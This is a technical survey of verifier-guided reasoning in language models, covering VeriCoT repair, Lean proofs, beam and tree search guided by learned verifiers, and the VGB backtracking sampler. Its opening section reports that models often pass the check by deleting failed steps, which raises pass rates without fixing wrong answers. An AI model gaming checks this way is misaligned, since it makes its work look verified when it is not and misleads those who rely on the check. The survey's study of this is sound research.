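VeriCoT gives a reason for each failed step, and the language model can use these reasons to revise its solution. Feng and colleagues gave the model the steps, formulas, premises and errors, asked for a new version, and ran the check again.

| Dataset | Solutions that pass, before and after | Correct answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% → 60.1% | 75.8% → 74.1% |
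| BioASQ | 25.3% → 33.4% | 81.4% → 82.0% |
| SARA | 15.2% → 25.2% | 80.0% → 81.4% |

Many more solutions passed after repair, but the answers hardly improved, and on ProofWriter they got slightly worse. If the solutions that had already passed stayed the same, about 78 percent of the newly passing ProofWriter solutions had correct answers, compared with 94 percent of those that passed at the first attempt. A pass after repair is therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer than a first-attempt pass. The language model can often satisfy the check by deleting whatever failed, as it did with the remark about jurisdiction. This makes the solution cleaner but doesn't correct a wrong answer. Including the premise judge's findings in the feedback made little difference.

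Developers can also use the verdicts to select training data. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 1,200 solutions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When trained on randomly chosen solutions, the model scored 78.5 percent on BioASQ and 47.3 percent on ProofWriter. When trained on solutions that had passed the check, it scored 79.7 and 51.1 percent, or about 4 and 15 more correct answers. They attribute the gain to the higher share of correct answers among the passing solutions. A developer who already knows the answers could select solutions with correct answers directly, so the method is most useful when the answers are unknown.

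They then trained the model further on about 900 pairs of solutions, one that passed and one that failed, to make it favor solutions that pass. As with repair, the pass rate rose more than accuracy did. It went from 22.9 to 26.8 percent on BioASQ and from 23.2 to 27.8 percent on ProofWriter, while accuracy changed by less than one point on each dataset.

### Proofs in Lean

Fully formal mathematics leaves less room for these errors. In Lean, a proof is code, and the proof assistant checks every inference. Each premise has to be an axiom, a result already proved in Lean, or an assumption in the theorem's statement, so a plausible but unproved claim can't go unnoticed. This prevents the false acceptances that language models make when they grade written proofs, but only for mathematics that someone has formalized. When OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model in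 October 2026, about 42 percent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and OpenAI acknowledged that some of the others could contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

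A reader who trusts Lean can skip the proof of a formal theorem, but still has to check that the theorem's statement and definitions mean what the author intended. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so Lean will confirm that 3 − 5 = 0. A formula copied symbol for symbol from a textbook may therefore mean something different in Lean. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning with Formal/Informal Statements* (2025) points out that judging a translation is difficult both for language models and for people who don't know Lean.

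Even when the formal theorem is the right one, its Lean proof may not match the written proof published with it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. It also published Lean code for the result. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the two and reports that one lemma in the written paper claims a stronger estimate than the Lean result it cites. The Lean check therefore doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. Anders Hansen, the Cambridge mathematician who led the study, still thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

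A mismatch like this needn't matter to a mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, because a faithful translation of the statement is enough. But VeriCoT is supposed to check the written argument itself, so it needs a faithful translation of every step and every added premise.

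## Beam search and tree search guided by learned verifiers

VeriCoT checks a solution after the language model has finished it. In a guided search, the verifier scores partial solutions, which may be only a step or two long, and the program uses the scores to choose which ones the generator continues.

### A prompted evaluator on the Game of 24

Tree of Thoughts uses a state verifier that needs no training. For each position in the Game of 24, GPT-4 lists possible next equations, then rates each resulting position three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program keeps the five best positions and repeats the process for three rounds, since each equation reduces the count of numbers by one and the game starts with four. On 100 fairly hard puzzles, Yao and colleagues measured a 74 percent success rate, compared with 4 percent when GPT-4 wrote out a solution in one pass.

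Keeping one position per round instead of five lowered the success rate to 45 percent. Yao and colleagues also sampled 100 one-pass solutions per puzzle, and at least one was correct for 49 percent of the puzzles. This comparison is reasonable for these puzzles because a program can recognize a correct solution. The search generated slightly less text than the 100 samples but cost $0.74 per puzzle, compared with $0.47.

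They then replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 in one role at a time. The search still solved 64 percent of the puzzles with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator, but only 31 percent with GPT-3.5 as the generator. The generator was therefore the main bottleneck, as in the NLProofS test with ideal components.

False rejections caused more trouble in small crosswords, where the program abandons a partly filled grid if GPT-4 rates any remaining clue as impossible. Some answers are rare words that GPT-4 didn't recognize, such as the obsolete "agend", which it took for a misspelling of "agenda", so the program sometimes abandoned a correct grid. When Yao and colleagues turned this pruning off, the search found the correct grid in 4 of 20 games, 3 of which it had failed to solve with pruning. Pruning still helped overall, despite the unreliable evaluator, because without it the share of correct words in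 the final grids fell from 60 to 41.5 percent.

### How accurate the verifier has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, varied the accuracy of a simulated verifier, which they call a discriminator. Their generator, a 13-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama, wrote database queries for two datasets and short Python programs for GSM8K problems. The verifier had access to the right answers and returned a program's true score s with probability τ, and 1 − s otherwise.

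They compared tree search with best-of-N selection, which they call re-ranking. Tree search consistently did worse when τ was 0.8 or lower, but its performance rose sharply at 0.9, where it began to overtake best-of-N.

One likely reason is how their tree search scores a partial program. The search has the generator complete the program several times and uses the highest score among the completions. Suppose a wrong first line has five completions, all of them wrong. The chance that at least one gets a reversed score is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent, with τ at 0.8, and 41 percent with τ at 0.9.

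Real verifiers fell short of the simulated threshold. The best one for database queries was a trained version of CodeLlama that also received the results of running each query. On Spider, the easier of the two query datasets, it scored a correct query higher than a wrong one 88.5 percent of the time. With this verifier, best-of-N answered 70.3 percent of the Spider questions correctly and tree search 67.5 percent. A perfect verifier would have raised these figures to 71.0 and 76.2 percent. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower than best-of-N.

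Chen and colleagues examined 61 cases in which best-of-N returned a correct program and tree search, using the same verifier, did not. In 35 of them, the verifier had scored a wrong program above a correct one. In the other 26, the search had ended before it found a correct program.

The 90 percent threshold applies to these tasks and this search. It probably doesn't carry over exactly to learned verifiers, because the simulated errors were random, whereas a learned verifier tends to misjudge the same kinds of step each time.

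### Step-level beam search

Most later experiments use a simpler search called step-level beam search. Its two settings are K, the number of candidates at each step, and b, the number of paths the program keeps.

1. The generator writes K first steps.
2. The verifier scores all K candidates, and the program keeps the b best.
3. The generator writes K ÷ b continuations of each kept path, which makes K candidates again.
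4. The program repeats stages 2 and 3 until every kept path has a final answer.

Suppose K is 6 and b is 2. Two of the six first steps can lead to the right answer, and the verifier scores them 0.62 and 0.55. The other four can't, and they score 0.81, 0.66, 0.40 and 0.30. The program keeps the steps scored 0.81 and 0.66. Every later candidate continues one of these, so the search can't reach the right answer. If b had been 3, the step scored 0.62 would also have been kept. Best-of-6 would have continued all six steps to an answer before scoring any of them.

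The natural verifier for this search is an outcome value model (OVM), which estimates the chance that a partial solution ends in the correct answer. Yu and colleagues, who introduced OVMs in 2023, compared guided search with sampling the same number of solutions independently and letting a verifier choose among them. Guided search generally gave more correct answers, but its advantage shrank as the number of solutions grew.

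Two of the same researchers later studied what happens as that number keeps growing. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested two generators, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on GSM8K and MATH. They trained an OVM for each generator on its own solutions, 50 per problem for GSM8K and 100 for MATH. They also trained PRMs on the Math-Shepherd labels, which come from sampled continuations, so both kinds of verifier estimate something close to reachability.

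### The crossover

Yu and colleagues measured coverage:

coverage = (problems with at least one correct solution among the samples) ÷ (all problems)

They compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the generator writes each solution independently, without verifier guidance. The sample size is the number of finished solutions, which for beam search equals b, the number of kept paths. They set K, the number of candidates generated and scored at each step, to 8 times b, so beam search with 32 kept paths had 256 candidates per step. For the same sample size, beam search therefore wrote roughly eight times as many steps as repeated sampling.

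Despite this extra work, guided search lost its lead over repeated sampling as the number of samples grew. On GSM8K, search guided by a PRM was more than 20 points ahead at one sample, behind at 16, and about 5 points behind at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search guided by an OVM at 4 samples and led by about 20 points at 32.

The next table gives the coverage of guided search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH. MATH problems range from level 1 (easiest) to level 5. For the last two rows, Yu and colleagues left the tested level out of the training data.

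| Problems | OVM, 1 sample | OVM, 32 samples | PRM, 1 sample | PRM, 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unseen in training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unseen in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

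At one sample, the verifier helps most on problems of medium difficulty. At 32 samples, guided search trails at every difficulty level, and with an OVM the deficit grows steadily as problems get harder. This counts against the method, which is supposed to help with hard problems that have few correct solutions. The PRMs did worse than the OVMs, and Yu and colleagues suspect this was partly due to noisy and missing labels in Math-Shepherd.

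Repeated sampling catches up because its attempts are independent. If the generator solves a problem 10 percent of the time, it has a 97 percent chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. But the paths in a beam search depend on the same selections. If the verifier's scores make the search drop every valid path on 30 percent of the problems, coverage can't exceed 70 percent, however many finished solutions the search returns.

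The kept paths can also be nearly the same. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, measured this in beam searches on GSM8K with Llama 3.1 8B. They sampled several continuations from the same partial solution and compared their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Most pairs had a similarity above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. More similar continuations also tended to lead to fewer distinct final answers (a correlation of about −0.5). Twenty continuations of one partial solution may therefore add little more coverage than two or three.

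### Selection failures

Increasing K while keeping b at 8 didn't help guided search either, and sometimes reduced its coverage. A larger set of candidates should be more likely to include a valid one, so Yu and colleagues examined what the program did with the valid ones.

They took OVM-guided searches with 8 kept paths and 64 candidates, and sorted the unsolved problems by cause. In a generation failure, the generator produced no valid candidate at some step. In a selection failure, valid candidates existed and the program kept none of them. Selection caused most of the failures in every setting:

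| Problems | Generator | Selection failures |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | DeepSeekMath 7B | 88.6% |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | 83.5% |
| MATH | DeepSeekMath 7B | 80.0% |
| MATH | Mistral 7B | 77.1% |
| Level 4, unseen in training | DeepSeekMath 7B | 84.3% |
| Level 5, unseen in training | DeepSeekMath 7B | 81.2% |

A selection failure usually leaves no valid candidates at the following steps, which would also fit the definition of a generation failure. The two shares add up to 100 percent, so Yu and colleagues presumably counted whichever failure came first.

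They also looked at the first step alone, with up to 256 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, more problems had at least one valid candidate, but the share of problems on which the OVM or PRM kept a valid one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. Across whole searches, selection failures were most common where valid candidates were rarest. If the search keeps eight of 64 candidates and half are valid, keeping a valid one is easy, but if only one is valid, the verifier has to rank it above at least 56 others.

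### What counted as a valid path

These shares depend on how Yu and colleagues decided that a partial solution was valid. They had the generator finish each one 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and called it valid if any continuation reached the correct answer. Many PRMs learn from this same hard label, and its weaknesses apply here too.

Counting a partial solution as valid only if some continuation reaches the right answer can miss valid paths on hard problems, and the verifier's decision to drop those paths is then not counted as an error. The test can also accept a flawed partial solution, because a single continuation may reach the right answer by luck or by correcting the earlier mistake.

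On hard problems, generous labels can make the verifier look worse than it is. Suppose all 64 candidates are equally good, and each has a 1 percent chance of leading to the correct answer. With 16 continuations each, about 15 percent of the candidates will have at least one success, so 9 or 10 will count as valid. A program that keeps any 8 of the 64 will miss all of these more than a quarter of the time. Each miss would count as a selection failure, even though no other choice would have been better.

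It is unclear how much such cases inflate the shares of 77 to 89 percent. They probably matter less on GSM8K, where the problems are easier and each candidate had only four chances to succeed, yet GSM8K had the highest share of selection failures. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that verifiers often drop good paths, but the exact split between generation and selection failures remains uncertain.

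### Two ways to rely less on the verifier

Yu and colleagues tried two changes to the selection stage. The first adds chance. Instead of always keeping the candidates with the highest scores, the program draws them at random, with

weight of a candidate = e^(score ÷ temperature)

At a low temperature, the best-scoring candidates are far more likely to survive. At a high temperature, the choice is close to random.

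The second change has the generator finish each partial solution once. The verifier scores the finished solution, and the program combines that score, r, with the score of the partial solution, v:

combined score = λ × r + (1 − λ) × v

The measure of success was how often the program kept at least one valid path. The table shows the percentage-point change from ordinary selection with an OVM for DeepSeekMath 7B.

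| Change | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4, unseen | Level 5, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +8.7 | +5.3 |
| Temperature 1 | +2.0 | +5.4 | +11.8 | +10.3 |
| Temperature 10 | +1.6 | +6.1 | +11.2 | +11.2 |
| One continuation, λ = 0.5 | +1.3 | −0.8 | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| One continuation, λ = 0.75 | +1.4 | −0.3 | +3.0 | +2.2 |
| One continuation, λ = 1 | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |

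The OVM learns to predict labels of 0 and 1, so its scores should mostly lie between those values. At a temperature of 10, a candidate with a score of 1 then has only about 1.1 times the weight of one with a score of 0. Choosing candidates this way is therefore almost random, yet it kept a valid path more often than choosing the eight highest scores. This may be because the top eight often share the same mistake, while a random eight are more varied.

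A search should still use its verifier, because choosing at random at every step would work much like repeated sampling and lose the advantage that guided search has at small sample sizes. Yu and colleagues measured only the selection stage, so their results don't show whether either change would prevent the crossover.

With rollouts, the program did best when λ was 1, meaning it used only the score of one finished continuation and ignored the score of the partial solution. The same OVM produced both scores. Its scores were apparently so much more reliable for finished solutions that scoring even one random continuation was more useful than scoring the partial solution directly.

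### Search methods on 23 problem sets

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compares several search methods by the accuracy of the single answer each returns. It uses 23 sets of mathematics problems, from school arithmetic to the AIME, a difficult American competition. All the experiments use one generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the 7-billion-parameter PRM that did well on ProcessBench.

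| Method | Accuracy | Tokens generated | Searches that reached an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, by the last step's score | 72.7% | 82 million | 98.2% |
| Beam search, four kept paths | 71.9% | 210 million | 96.5% |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 56 million | 97.9% |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 187 million | 98.2% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 million | 97.8% |
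| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 million | 52.7% |

The accuracy figures are averages over the 23 sets. None of the searches beat best-of-8, although the differences for beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not statistically significant. Monte Carlo tree search generated about eleven times as much text as best-of-8. Its lower average comes entirely from one set of multiple-choice science questions, where it scored 31.7 percent and best-of-8 scored 74.0. On the other 22 sets, it averaged 73.0 percent and best-of-8 averaged 72.6.

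On average, 79.8 percent of the problems had at least one correct solution among the eight samples. A majority vote gave the right answer on 71.4 percent, so choosing a correct sample whenever one existed would have added 8.4 points. Using the PRM added only 1.3.

Greedy best-first search did far worse than the others. It always extends the highest-scoring unfinished solution anywhere in the tree. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that classical versions of this search can guarantee the best result if their estimates meet certain conditions. A learned score offers no such guarantee. Suppose eight first steps score between 0.91 and 0.95, and every continuation of the best one scores below 0.90. The search then extends the other seven first steps before it continues any path to a third step. Something like this probably happened here, because nearly half of the searches never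 reached an answer. A version that favored longer solutions did only slightly better, at 48.1 percent.

Cinquin and colleagues also designed a search that samples candidates at each step until the expected gain in PRM score from one more falls below a threshold, then keeps the highest-scoring candidate. Its accuracy was 70.5 percent with a constant threshold and 71.4 percent with one that rose during the search. Raising the number of candidates in greedy search from 6 to 20 more than tripled the tokens and didn't increase accuracy. In both cases the search could find higher-scoring steps, but they didn't lead to more correct answers, as they should have if higher scores reliably meant better steps.

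### Why early scores are less reliable

Cinquin and colleagues then correlated the PRM's scores with whether the final answer was correct. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was higher on GSM8K and MATH, which the PRM's developers had used for training, than on the other datasets.

They attribute the decline to the PRM, but even a perfect verifier would show some decline, because early in a solution the result depends on what the generator does next. Suppose half of the partial solutions have a 30 percent chance of ending correctly and the other half a 70 percent chance. A verifier that gave exactly these probabilities would have a correlation of only 0.4 with the final result. Near the end, most solutions are clearly right or wrong, so a perfect verifier's correlation would be close to 1. The PRM's 0.5 at that point is therefore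 stronger evidence of poor judgement than its 0.37 earlier.

Both causes have the same effect on the search, because an early score gives little information about the answer. Best-of-8 never uses early scores. Greedy search and beam search both make their first choices when the scores are least informative, but beam search keeps several paths, so one wrong ranking is less likely to eliminate every path to the correct answer.

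Cinquin and colleagues' version of Monte Carlo tree search avoids the problem but requires a lot of computation. Unlike FAME, it finishes every new path and guides later trials using only the PRM's scores of finished solutions. This is consistent with Yu and colleagues' result for λ = 1, where the score of one finished continuation was more useful than the partial solution's score.

### Coverage and the final choice

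Most applications end with choosing one answer, and coverage doesn't measure that step. If 1 of 32 solutions is correct, the problem counts as covered, but a majority vote will probably fail and a verifier may not pick the correct solution. Guided search could cover fewer problems and still return more correct answers if a larger share of its solutions were correct on the problems it covers.

The crossover in coverage therefore doesn't necessarily mean a crossover in accuracy. The 2023 OVM paper included the final choice of answer in its evaluation, and guided search stayed slightly ahead or drew level at up to 100 sampled solutions. Coverage is the right measure where a program can recognize a correct result, as in the Game of 24 or a proof in Lean. Yu and colleagues defend using coverage for this reason and because accuracy can't exceed it.

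Both studies also used generators with 7 billion parameters, all from 2023 or 2024. Cinquin and colleagues tested a single generator with a single PRM. Yu and colleagues didn't vary the size of the verifier or the amount of training data, and they acknowledge that larger verifiers and more data might reduce the selection failures.

Huang and colleagues ran beam search on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, guided either by a PRM or by the generator's own confidence, measured as the average log-probability of the tokens it generated. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, accuracy was 86.3 percent with the PRM and 86.7 percent with confidence. On the 2024 AIME, it was 33.3 percent with either. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the PRM added about two percentage points on each benchmark. This PRM was therefore less useful with the stronger generator, though a PRM trained on stronger solutions might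 do better.

### Newer verifiers

A different verifier can reverse the effect of a larger budget. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, trained a verifier to estimate how much the beginning of a solution helps a solver:

gain = (chance of solving the problem with this beginning) − (chance of solving it from scratch)

They estimated both chances by having a group of small language models attempt each problem with and without the beginning. They trained their verifier, PUM, on 280,000 comparisons, each between two beginnings for the same problem. The next table gives the accuracy of beam search on MATH-500 with Llama 3.1 8B as the generator. The PRM and the conditional reward model, which links partial solutions to final outcomes, learned from Math-Shepherd labels. The value model learned from the same beginnings as PUM.

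| Verifier | 4 candidates | 8 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM | 43.2% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 23.0% |
| Value model | 42.8% | 45.0% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Conditional reward model | 50.2% | 53.2% | 57.8% | 65.6% |
| PUM | 57.4% | 60.0% | 68.0% | 73.6% |

With the PRM, going from 4 to 100 candidates nearly halved final-answer accuracy, which is consistent with the finding that adding candidates can make guided search worse. The larger search did better with each of the other three verifiers, so beam search does not inherently fail at large budgets.

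Subtracting the chance of solving a problem from scratch can't by itself explain the improvement, although Zhou and colleagues credit the idea of gain. All candidates in a beam search belong to the same problem, so for any one solver, the subtraction lowers their scores equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. If a model solves a problem 40 percent of the time from scratch, 70 percent with beginning A and 50 percent with beginning B, the gains are 30 and 10 points, and A ranks first either way. The advantage over the value model more likely comes from using several solvers or from training on comparisons. The table compares only verifiers, so it doesn't show whether beam search with PUM would beat best-of-N with PUM.

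A second comparison supports the use of outcomes in training. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* tested beam search with a small Qwen3 generator, keeping four paths and sampling up to 12 continuations per path. An OVM remained competitive, while a PRM trained on automatically estimated step labels did much worse, and its results varied more with the number of continuations. The paper's own verifier, which learns from both steps and outcomes, beat the OVM by 4.9 percent at the largest setting.

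Outside mathematics, the results are mixed. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) applies beam search to open-ended questions, with a language model scoring the promise of each partial response from 0 to 100. Larger search budgets helped in every setting, and the search usually beat writing one response directly. But with Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the search did worse than direct writing, especially at small budgets.

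The choice of baseline also affects how useful guided search appears. A survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, concludes that tree search works best when a program can check the final result or the verifier is very accurate. In such domains, it reports typical gains of 10 to 40 percent over greedy decoding, which writes a single solution. Best-of-8 also beats a single solution in most cases, so these gains don't show that searching among partial solutions is better than sampling complete ones.

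### Accepting steps by chance

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, use random selection throughout a search. Their method, VGSC, writes several solutions independently and takes a majority vote on the answers. Within each solution, the generator proposes one next step at a time, and the program accepts it with a probability of

acceptance probability = (step score × outcome score)^α

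The step score estimates whether the step is correct, and the outcome score estimates whether the solution can still reach a correct answer. A higher α makes the program more selective.

Suppose the generator proposes a step that merely restates the problem, with a step score of 0.98 and an outcome score of 0.2. With α at 1, the program accepts it about 20 percent of the time. A useful but slightly doubtful step with scores of 0.85 and 0.7 has about a 60 percent chance of being accepted. A PRM that scored only correctness would have ranked the restatement higher.

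If the program rejects five proposals in a row, it chooses one of them at random, favoring those with higher acceptance probabilities. The program used this fallback for a large share of the steps, about 46 percent when α was 1 and up to 71 percent when α was much higher, although Fadeeva and colleagues call this relatively infrequent.

Unlike beam search, VGSC never drops one solution to make room for another, so an overrated step can spoil only the solution that contains it. Fadeeva and colleagues tested the method with three small generators on mathematics, science, commonsense and logic questions. They report higher average accuracy than with beam search or voting, and fewer generated tokens. This is better evidence for random selection than Yu and colleagues' test of single selection stages, because it measures the accuracy of final answers. But VGSC also adds an outcome score and a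 vote, so the gain doesn't come from randomness alone. Once VGSC accepts a step, it keeps that step for the rest of the solution, even if every continuation scores badly.

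## VGB: how small verifier errors grow and what backtracking repairs

Guided search often drops valid paths even when its verifier does well on tests of single steps, partly because a long solution requires many selections. Suppose a valid path has a 0.95 probability of surviving each selection, independently of the others. Its probability of surviving ten selections is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and its probability of surviving fifty is about 0.08. To survive ten selections with a probability of 0.95, it would need a probability of about 0.995 at each one.

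Valid steps may also be rare, in which case more of the steps the verifier accepts are wrong, even if its error rates stay the same. For example, a verifier might accept 90 percent of correct steps and 10 percent of wrong ones. Half of the steps it accepts are then wrong if 10 percent of all steps are correct, and about 92 percent are wrong if only 1 percent are correct.

A search also favors the steps that the verifier overrates most, as Entailer does when it chooses the highest-scoring proof. A verifier that badly overrates 2 percent of wrong steps looks good when tested on single steps. But if its errors are independent, it will badly overrate at least one of 64 wrong candidates 73 percent of the time. Accuracy on ordinary steps can therefore overstate accuracy on the steps that a search selects.

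### Soundness and completeness mistakes

*Verify to Amplify* counts false acceptances and false rejections separately because they have different consequences. After a false acceptance, which it calls a soundness mistake, the system builds on a wrong step and may return a wrong answer. After a false rejection, which it calls a completeness mistake, the system can ask the generator to try again. If the system is allowed to abstain, the worst outcome of a false rejection is that it abstains on a problem it could have solved. Beam search always returns something, so a false rejection there can also lead to a wrong answer.

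In the paper's setting, a verifier learns from corrections. Given a problem and a written solution, it marks the first wrong step or indicates that there is none, and an expert then reveals the right response. Marking a step too late is a soundness mistake, and marking one too early is a completeness mistake. The results hold for any sequence of solutions, even when the verifier's earlier decisions influence what the generator writes next. The learner starts with a known set of candidate verifiers, and the main results assume that one of them always agrees with the expert.

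A learner that avoids every soundness mistake may have to make many completeness mistakes. Suppose there are 100 kinds of step and 100 candidate verifiers, each of which rejects exactly one kind. A learner that must never accept a wrong step has to reject each new kind it sees, because one of the remaining candidates rejects it. It could make 99 completeness mistakes before it knows which candidate is right. A learner allowed one soundness mistake can accept everything until the expert corrects it, which identifies the right candidate.

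The algorithm takes a budget of k soundness mistakes and goes through the solution step by step:

1. It divides the remaining candidates into those that accept the step and those that reject it.
2. It calculates how many further mistakes it could make in the worst case if it accepts the step and is wrong. Only the candidates that reject the step would remain, and the budget would fall by one.
3. It makes the same calculation for rejecting the step and being wrong. Only the candidates that accept the step would remain, and the budget would stay the same.
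4. It chooses the response with the lower number. Once the budget is zero, it rejects any step that at least one remaining candidate rejects.

After each mistake, it removes the candidates that disagree with the expert's correction.

This algorithm never exceeds its budget of soundness mistakes, and it makes at most m mistakes in total, where m depends on the set of candidates and on k. No deterministic algorithm with the same budget can guarantee a lower total. For a set of n candidates, m is at most the largest whole number that satisfies

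C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k + 1) ≤ n

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. With 10,000 candidates, the formula gives these limits:

| Soundness mistakes allowed | Limit on all mistakes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9,999 |
| 1 | 140 |
| 2 | 39 |
| 12 | 13 |

Allowing even one soundness mistake lowers the limit enormously, and allowing more than a few adds little.

### Improving a weak generator

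The paper then uses such a verifier to improve a weak generator. The generator only needs a minimum probability, α, of writing a correct next step when all the steps so far are correct. If α is 0.5, the generator might complete a ten-step solution correctly only once in about 1,000 attempts. But with a perfect verifier and 20 attempts at each step, the chance of finding no correct option at a given step would be less than one in a million. Several generators can also work together, as long as at least one can continue the solution at each point.

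Limiting a learned verifier's mistakes during training also limits its error rate afterwards. Suppose a verifier with a budget of 5 soundness mistakes trains on 1,000 randomly drawn problems. It accepts a wrong step on at most 5 of them. If we stop training at a random point and keep that version of the verifier, it should accept a wrong step on at most about 0.5 percent of new problems, on average. The limit on completeness mistakes similarly limits how often the system abstains. The paper puts more emphasis on limiting soundness mistakes because the rate of wrong solutions depends on them. But it also stresses choosing the budget carefully, because one that is too strict can cause many completeness mistakes.

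The verifier should train on the solutions that its own decisions produce, rather than on recordings of the generator working with an expert. *Verify to Amplify* constructs a case in which the learned verifier makes an early false rejection that the expert would not have made. The generator responds with a kind of wrong step that rarely appears in the recordings, and the verifier accepts it. In such cases, training on recordings can multiply the rate of soundness mistakes by a factor that grows with the complexity of the set of candidates.

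These results require the expert to find the first error in each training solution, although a small set of correct solutions for each problem can sometimes replace the expert. A partial solution also counts as correct only if the generator can continue from it to a full solution. In the Game of 24, the expert would have to reject 4 + 9 = 13 when it leaves 10, 13 and 13, because those numbers cannot make 24.

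### A small bias in a long string

A verifier that gives graded scores can mislead a search even if each of its errors is small. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) study how this happens and propose a search that can undo its steps. They want to sample correct solutions in the same proportions as the generator would write them. If the generator writes one correct solution twice as often as another, the search should too. This keeps the results varied, whereas a search for the highest score may return the same solution every time.

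The true value of a partial solution is the probability that the generator completes it correctly, the same quantity that an outcome value model (OVM) estimates. (In the general version, it is the average of a numerical weight that finished solutions receive.) If the program knows the true values, it can sample in the right proportions by choosing each next step with

probability of a step ∝ (generator's probability of the step) × (value after the step)

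where ∝ means "is proportional to". Rohatgi and colleagues call this action-level rejection sampling. Because it never removes a step, we can call it one-way sampling for short.

In practice, the program has only an approximate value, which a network learns from sampled solutions. The paper's first example shows how a small error in this value can grow. A generator writes strings of the letters a, b and c, choosing each letter with equal probability, and a string is correct if it contains no c. As long as no c has appeared, a and b are equally good choices, so one-way sampling with the true values picks each half the time. If the approximate value is 10 percent too high whenever the latest letter is a, the program picks a with probability 1.1 ÷ 2.1, or 52.4 percent.

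A correct string of 400 letters should contain 200 a's on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The biased program averages about 209.5, a shift of nearly one standard deviation. As a result, 69 percent of its strings contain 205 or more a's, compared with about 33 percent of all correct strings. The shift grows in proportion to the length, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root, so the bias is easier to see in longer strings. At 1,600 letters, the shift is 1.9 standard deviations.

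No approximate value is more than 10 percent wrong, however long the string, but the error grows because one-way sampling applies the bias again at every letter. One-way sampling writes the string of 400 a's more than 100 million times as often as it should. All of its strings are still correct, so in this example the error only changes how often each string appears.

The bias compounds because the approximate values are inconsistent with each other. A partial solution's true value is the average of the values after each possible next step, weighted by the generator's probabilities. If the approximate values also had this property, they would be the exact values for a slightly different target, and one-way sampling would not amplify their errors. But training a network to learn the value of each partial solution separately does not enforce this property.

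### A verifier that is one step late

In the second example, the generator writes zeros and ones with equal probability, but the target favors ones, so each digit should be a one about 73 percent of the time. The approximate value of a partial string is the true value from one digit earlier, so it doesn't depend on the latest digit. One-way sampling therefore picks zeros and ones equally often, as if it had no verifier. The verifier's score does reflect each digit, but only after the program has added the next one. Verifiers of written reasoning may have a similar delay, which is why PRO also looks at later steps.

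### Beam search with exact values

Beam search can fail even when all the values are exact, because it keeps the paths with the highest average reward, and the best reward may be rare. In another example from the paper, solutions are strings of 20 binary digits with rewards between 0 and 1. Any string that begins with 1 earns 2⁻⁹, or about 0.002. A string that begins with 0 earns 1 if its last ten digits are all zeros, and 0 otherwise. The average reward after a 0 is 2⁻¹⁰, half the average after a 1. A beam search with up to 512 paths therefore eventually drops every string that begins with 0 and earns only 0.002. One-way sampling with the same exact values starts with 0 a third of the time, and then reaches a string that earns the full reward.

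### The random walk

VGB, short for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking, adds one kind of move to one-way sampling. At each point, the program can add a step or remove the latest one, and it chooses at random with these weights:

weight of adding a step = (generator's probability of the step) × (score after the step)

weight of removing the latest step = score of the current partial solution

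The program also does nothing half of the time, which the mathematical analysis requires. The method generalizes Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum's 1989 random walk, which uses rough estimates of how many solutions a problem has to draw accurate random samples of them.

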